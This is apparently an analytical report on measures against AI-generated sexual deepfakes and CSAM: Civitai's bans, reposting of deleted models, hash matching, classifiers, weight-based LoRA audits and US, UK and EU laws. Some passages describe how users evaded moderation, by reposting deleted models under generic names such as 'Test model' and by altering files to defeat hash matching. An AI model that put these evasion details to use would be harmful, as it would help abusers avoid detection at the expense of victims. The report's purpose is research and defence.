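Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* reports that outside developers produced an open version of the fine-tuning method DreamBooth in 12 days and cut its hardware requirements by 79% over the next 25 days. These improvements also made it much easier to create sexual fakes of private individuals.

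Research also depends on open weights. Outside researchers could test whether erasure survives fine-tuning only because they could change the models. The archival copy of version 1.5 lists testing older models among its purposes. Ben Brooks of Stability AI made the related argument to the US Senate that open models promote transparency.

Kamachee and colleagues agree that open models support safety research and keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and they don't propose banning powerful ones. They also note that a model needs almost the same abilities to generate consensual sexual images as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), so suppressing one restricts the other. Staged release is harder for universities and small developers, who may not be able to afford to run a hosted service first.

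### Data that would settle the question

To find out whether staging reduces harm, researchers would have to compare similar models, some released in stages and others all at once, and count the abusive images people made with each. They would also have to track abuse of other models, because abusers might switch to those. Developers would need to disclose what misuse they saw during the restricted stage and what they changed before the full release.

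Nobody appears to have assembled such data. No developer in the video study reported a staged release, so the study cannot compare staged releases with others. Kamachee and colleagues asked all ten developers for more information and received one brief reply.

Some of the necessary records probably exist, but different organisations hold them. Developers can log requests to their hosted models, platforms record downloads, and hotlines have metadata from some abusive images. Monthly counts of those images by base model would show how soon abuse follows a new open release and whether it declines after a withdrawal. Hotlines could publish these counts without revealing any image or victim.

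## Platform moderation and law: measured effects

Sites that host image models have removed tens of thousands of them, and governments have passed laws against sexual deepfakes and the tools that make them. These actions changed what people can find on particular sites. There is almost no evidence that people now make fewer abusive images, because the published counts cover only removals or activity on one site. Users have also reposted many of the removed models elsewhere.

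### Civitai's rules and the payment companies

Until 2025, Civitai allowed models of real people but prohibited sexual pictures of them. It could enforce that rule on its own website, including its image generator, but not on users' computers. 404 Media reported that Civitai added two moderation measures to the generator on the day the outlet published an investigation into the site. Sexual images also became unavailable there for a time. Civitai soon notified users that it had found a possible new computing supplier and that such images could return the next day.

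404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found that at least one of the platform's paid requests was for a model of a private person with no significant online presence.

Payment companies caused much larger changes. In April 2025, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It also stopped creators from earning money with content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The site still lost its card processor the following month, and from 23 May users could no longer buy its currency or start new memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

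On 22 May 2025, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, including harmless ones (*Policy Update*, 2025). The ban covered private individuals, celebrities, and fan art of film characters who look like the actors playing them. Civitai said it had to complete the change that week to continue talks with specialist payment partners. It also cited the US Take It Down Act, signed days earlier, and the EU's AI Act. Neither law required a site to delete every harmless portrait model, so the payment partners' demand better explains how broad and sudden the ban was.

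Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the ban, according to 404 Media, which used data from Wagner and Cetinic. Researchers had counted about 34,000 such models around the start of the year. At the rate of late 2024, users would have added roughly 10,000 more before the ban. The remaining difference may be models that lacked the tags or flags used in the earlier counts.

At the end of July, Stability AI prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models, and Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that Stability AI's core models would no longer be available in its generator. The removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded. Civitai also blocked visitors from the UK because of the country's Online Safety Act.

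According to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, Civitai split into separate sites for safe and mature content in April 2026, largely because of pressure from payment processors. *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a page by its competitor Sogni, adds that the full catalogue moved to the mature site, which accepts only cryptocurrency. A count of sexual models on the original site would therefore have fallen sharply that month, although most of the models had only moved to the other site.

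### A 12% fall in published images

*Beyond the Peak* (2025), written by a Civitai user, reports that users published 12% fewer generated images in the first four days of July 2025 than they averaged over the same days of March, April, May and June. It links the drop to the policy changes that began in April.

The comparison is too rough to show what the policies did. Two of the four earlier periods, in May and June, came after the April rules, so the average mixes time before and after those rules. The July days were all weekdays, and one was a US public holiday, whereas the periods in March, May and June each included part of a weekend. Users could also no longer buy the site's currency with a card, which would reduce harmless activity too.

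Even a reliable fall of 12% would be weak evidence of reduced harm, because the count covers published images of every kind, from landscapes to pornography, and leaves out everything people generated on their own computers.

### Reposted models

404 Media found that more than 5,000 of the deleted models were available on Hugging Face by July 2025. Civitai had given uploaders short notice before removing their models, and users had already begun to organise an archive. Hundreds of users joined a chat channel for finding and reposting removed models, and some shared a program that copied models in batches.

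The copies had generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users looked them up on a separate website that linked each old Civitai page to its new copies. 404 Media identified the copies using a list from Wagner and Cetinic that gave each deleted model's name, old address and digital fingerprint.

Hugging Face could in principle use the same fingerprints to find exact copies. Its rules prohibited sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly forbid models of real people. The company did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate the models.

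The reposted files are roughly 10% of those Civitai deleted. They could account for a much larger share of actual use if archivists saved the most popular models first, or a smaller share if few people knew how to find the copies. Other creators moved to a rival hosting site, which soon announced restrictions under pressure from payment processors. Payment companies can thus put pressure on the commercial sites users move to, but they have less influence over free archives and sites that take cryptocurrency.

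Later counts are consistent with both a real decline and better concealment. Wang and colleagues found 935 openly advertised models of real people in May 2026, but that count would not include one hidden under a name like "Test model". Members of one anonymous forum were also still sharing LoRAs of female celebrities after the ban. The ban probably made such models harder for casual users to find, at least temporarily, as 404 Media had expected in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, but it did not remove them from circulation.

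### How to tell displacement from a real fall

A fall in activity on one site is displacement if users do the same thing elsewhere. Suppose people download 1,000 models of real people a month from a large site and 200 from all other sites together, and the large site then bans these models. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented numbers.

| Monthly downloads | Before the ban | After, if most users move | After, if few users move |
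|---|---|---|---|
| Site with the ban | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All other sites | 200 | 900 | 250 |
| Total | 1,200 | 900 | 250 |

Someone who looks only at the large site sees a fall of 100% in both cases. The total falls by 25% in one and by 79% in the other. The displaced share is the rise elsewhere divided by the fall on the site with the ban:

700 / 1,000 = 70%, or 50 / 1,000 = 5%

Some of the rise on other sites might have happened without the ban. If downloads of harmless models, such as art styles, grew by 50% on those sites over the same months, downloads of real-person models would probably have grown from 200 to 300 anyway. Only 600 of the 700 extra downloads in the first outcome would then count as displacement. This correction would be imperfect for Civitai, because its payment problems may also have driven away people who wanted art styles.

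Researchers could make this comparison with Wagner and Cetinic's list. They would search other sites for the deleted files every month, record their downloads, and do the same for a matched group of files that Civitai kept. They would also need the download counts from before the ban. Searching by exact fingerprint would miss altered copies and new models of the same people, so the result would be a minimum estimate of displacement.

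Abuse could also continue unchanged if all downloads stopped, because people can keep using models they saved before the ban. Measuring harm requires a figure that doesn't depend on where the model came from, such as the share of people who report being the subject of a sexual fake. Researchers can ask the same survey question before and after a policy takes effect, in places with and without it.

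### Matching known files

Platforms have three main ways to find abusive content before users report it: they can compare files with lists of known material, classify new images, or examine the weights of an uploaded model.

Matching relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. A cryptographic hash, such as the SHA-256 hash Civitai uses for models, changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. Two different files almost never have the same cryptographic hash, but anyone can evade matching by saving the model in a slightly different form. A perceptual hash summarises the visible pattern of a picture, so a resized or compressed copy still produces a similar hash.

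Both kinds of matching find only material that someone has already identified. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* points out that perceptual hashing can't flag a newly generated image, because the image isn't on any list. Companies therefore combine matching with classifiers. For example, OpenAI checks for known CSAM with hashes and uses a classifier from Thorn to look for new material in uploads.

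### OpenAI's classifier for new images

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released its own CSAM classifier and a model card, which describes how the classifier works and performs. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with help from NCMEC. It estimates whether an image is CSAM and separately signals whether the image may be AI-generated.

OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520, including the same 100, and the share of correct flags would rise from 10% to 19%. Reviewers would spend less time on innocent images.

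Three companies tested it before the release, and each reported a different measure:

- **fal**, which runs image and video models for customers, said reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM.
- **invideo AI**, a video-making service, said one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- **SafetyKit**, a moderation company, said the classifier detected 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children.

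The 72% is precision, the share of flags that are correct, and the 90% is recall, the share of abusive material that the classifier finds. Precision depends heavily on how common abuse is. Suppose a classifier finds 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. On a service with 100 abusive images among a million, it would raise 85 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. With 10,000 abusive images in the million, about 90% would be correct. A site where abuse is rare, such as one that hosts holiday photographs, therefore can't expect the precision that fal reported.

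The classifier also protects some children less well than others. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate was therefore about 39% for the first group and 10% to 16% for the others, which makes the first rate 2.5 to 4 times as high. The categories are American racial labels, which describe appearance only loosely.

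Outsiders can't tell whether rival classifiers do better, because their developers publish no comparable figures. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with revealing the gap and expect it to investigate the causes. According to Tech Policy Press, trust and safety engineers choosing a tool usually don't even know what share of AI-generated CSAM it misses.

Organisations can use the classifier for free if they can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says its free program provides both functions, so a small site would no longer need to pay for them. Cost is therefore becoming a weaker reason for a model-sharing site not to check its galleries. But the classifier examines only images that reach a service, and someone who generates CSAM at home has no reason to run it.

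### Why testers can't simply generate an image

Safety testers normally find out what a model can do by prompting it and looking at the results. Testing for CSAM this way would be a crime in the US and several other countries, whatever the tester's purpose and even if the attempt fails. A platform that suspects an uploaded LoRA can generate CSAM therefore can't legally check by running it. It also can't rely on the LoRA's description, because the uploader writes it.

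This restriction also affects research methods. One earlier technique avoids generating images but needs a few pictures of the target concept, which researchers can't lawfully use in this case. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn (*Evaluation without Generation*, 2026) also avoided searching for inputs that would make a harmful LoRA easier to recognise. They feared that the search might lead to inputs that produce CSAM, and that a court could regard the search as intent to produce it.

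### Auditing a LoRA from its internal responses

The MIT method, called Gaussian probing, detects what a LoRA was trained on without producing a picture. It works in four steps:

1. The program attaches the LoRA to its base model and feeds in random noise, with no text prompt.
2. It runs the denoising steps and records the numbers inside selected layers.
3. It averages these numbers over the steps and over many noise samples.
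4. A simple classifier, trained on LoRAs of known type, compares the averages with those of harmless, adult sexual and CSAM models.

For one layer, the result is

Φ = (1 / mT) · Σ H(noise sample, step)

Here H is the layer's list of numbers, m is the number of noise samples and T is the number of steps. The program never decodes the result into an image. The idea is that training on a particular kind of picture shifts the model's internal responses even to pure noise.

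The researchers obtained access to confirmed CSAM LoRAs through authorised organisations and did not handle the images used to train them. They had 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for Stable Diffusion XL and 74 for FLUX.1 [dev], along with about 1,000 harmless and adult sexual LoRAs from Civitai. The method recognised every CSAM LoRA. For the two Stable Diffusion models, it mistook fewer than 1% of the harmless LoRAs for CSAM. For FLUX.1 [dev], it wrongly flagged 4.21% of the harmless LoRAs and flagged 1.90% of the adult ones. Some of the flagged adult LoRAs might have been trained on abuse images, so the researchers recommend further inspection.

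WebWire overstates the result by calling it 100% accuracy. The 100% is recall, which doesn't count false alarms. The recall is also uncertain because there were so few examples. If the true rate for Stable Diffusion 1.5 were 85%, the method would still find all 18 about one time in twenty. Suriyakumar and colleagues say the results show that the groups can be separated in their data, but not that detection would be nearly perfect in practice.

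On a large site, most flags would be false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 uploaded FLUX LoRAs were made for CSAM, a tool with the measured error rate for harmless models would flag all 100 and about 4,200 others, so only about 2% of the flags would be correct. The tool would still narrow the site's search from 100,000 files to about 4,300, but the site would have to judge each of those without generating a picture.

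Gaussian probing seems to respond to content and not merely to how people train sexual models. On Civitai, sexual LoRAs tend to be larger and have larger weight changes, which a classifier can rely on instead of content. When the researchers removed the differences in size from the weights, the score of a classifier based on the raw weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943. The score measures how well each method separates adult sexual LoRAs from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

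The method looks for LoRAs trained directly on abusive material, so it can miss cases where the abusive capability comes from a combination of models, none of which is specialised for CSAM.

### Screening the weights alone

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has developed a cheaper test that doesn't run the model at all. A LoRA changes a layer's weights by the product BA. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* extracts the strongest direction in which that change pushes the layer's output. In the simplest case, the change is

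BA = γ·w·aᵀ

where a is the cue that activates the LoRA, w is the direction it adds to the picture's internal representation, and γ is its strength. The test uses only w. A creator who changes the trigger word or scales the file up or down alters a or γ, but leaves w the same.

The institute's researchers trained 957 harmless LoRAs on seven categories, including faces, birds and textures. A simple classifier using w separated the categories with a score of 0.976, about as well as Gaussian probing. In a further test, a classifier distinguished LoRAs of children, young people and adults with a score of 0.993.

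The tests used age as a lawful but incomplete proxy for CSAM. A parent's LoRA for birthday pictures would also be correctly identified as a child's likeness, so a platform would need another signal, such as sexual content, before treating the file as abusive. The researchers also made the LoRAs in these tests themselves, whereas the MIT team tested real CSAM adapters. Neither study measured what happened to abuse after a platform began screening uploads.

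### The Safety by Design commitments

Thorn coordinates the main voluntary programme in this field, Safety by Design. In April 2024, companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Stability AI and Civitai committed to its principles for preventing AI-generated CSAM. Under these principles, companies should keep abuse material out of training data, check models before release, and remove from their platforms models that others have built for abuse.

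In 2025, Thorn reported that companies had made progress, mainly in filtering training data, but this does not show how much abuse followed. Thorn is also not a detached observer, since it supplies detection tools to the industry and helped develop the MIT method.

Civitai has made more progress in safeguarding its own image generator than in detecting harmful models on its site. The generator uses a form of concept erasure to prevent CSAM, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues, and users can't fine-tune the erasure away because Civitai controls the service. But the site still relied on users or outside organisations to report harmful models that people had uploaded. Others may have downloaded a model by the time it is reported.

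### What the US, UK and EU laws reach

Laws differ in whether they apply to the model, the service or the image. Hawkins and colleagues noted in early 2025 that the US had no federal ban on generating non-consensual intimate images, and that critics faulted the UK's Online Safety Act for covering the sharing of sexual fakes but not their creation. Three newer measures go further, each in a different way.

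The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, or to threaten to do so. The ban covers AI-generated images that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from real ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Act does not prohibit making or sharing a model, and it doesn't cover an image that its maker keeps private.

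The UK government's crime and policing legislation makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator that someone has made or adapted to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence can cover a LoRA file even if police find no images made with it. It does not cover an ordinary base model unless someone has adapted the model for that purpose.

A separate provision lets the government authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or NCII. This addresses the legal obstacle that led the MIT team to work without images. Authorised testers could also check whether erasure holds for this content itself, instead of using stand-ins such as a child wearing glasses. They would need authorisation to test fine-tuned versions to find out whether safeguards survive further training.

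The EU AI Act's ban on nudification apps, which also covers AI-generated CSAM, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Act's prohibitions apply to AI systems that companies offer or put to use, so the ban clearly covers a nudify app or website. It less clearly covers model weights on their own, because the Act distinguishes a model from the complete system someone builds with it.

| Measure | Model | Service | Image |
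|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | No | Must remove reported images | Prohibits publishing it or threatening to |
| UK offence for CSAM generators | Yes, if made or adapted for CSAM | Yes, if built for the same purpose | No, but other UK laws prohibit CSAM |
| EU nudification ban | Unclear for weights alone | Yes | Not directly |

Which of these laws applies to a shared fine-tune depends on what it was trained to make and how it is used. The UK offence covers a LoRA trained to make CSAM of a particular child but not an ordinary portrait LoRA of an actress, which is also legal to share under the Take It Down Act. That Act applies if someone publishes a realistic fake nude made with the portrait LoRA, and the EU ban applies if someone builds the LoRA into an undressing app for European customers.

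It is too early to measure the effect of these laws on abuse. The EU ban is days old, and platforms have had to meet the 48-hour rule for just over six months. Hotlines found more AI-generated CSAM in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but those totals cover material from many countries, so they can't show whether any one law failed.

Counts of removals and prosecutions are also easy to misread. If platforms remove twice as many images after the 48-hour rule, victims may have more images to report, or more of them may know that they can get images removed. A rise in prosecutions is ambiguous in the same way. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual fake of someone connected with their school. Asking the identically worded question every year in several countries would show whether such fakes became rarer after a law took effect,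 regardless of which model or site the makers used.
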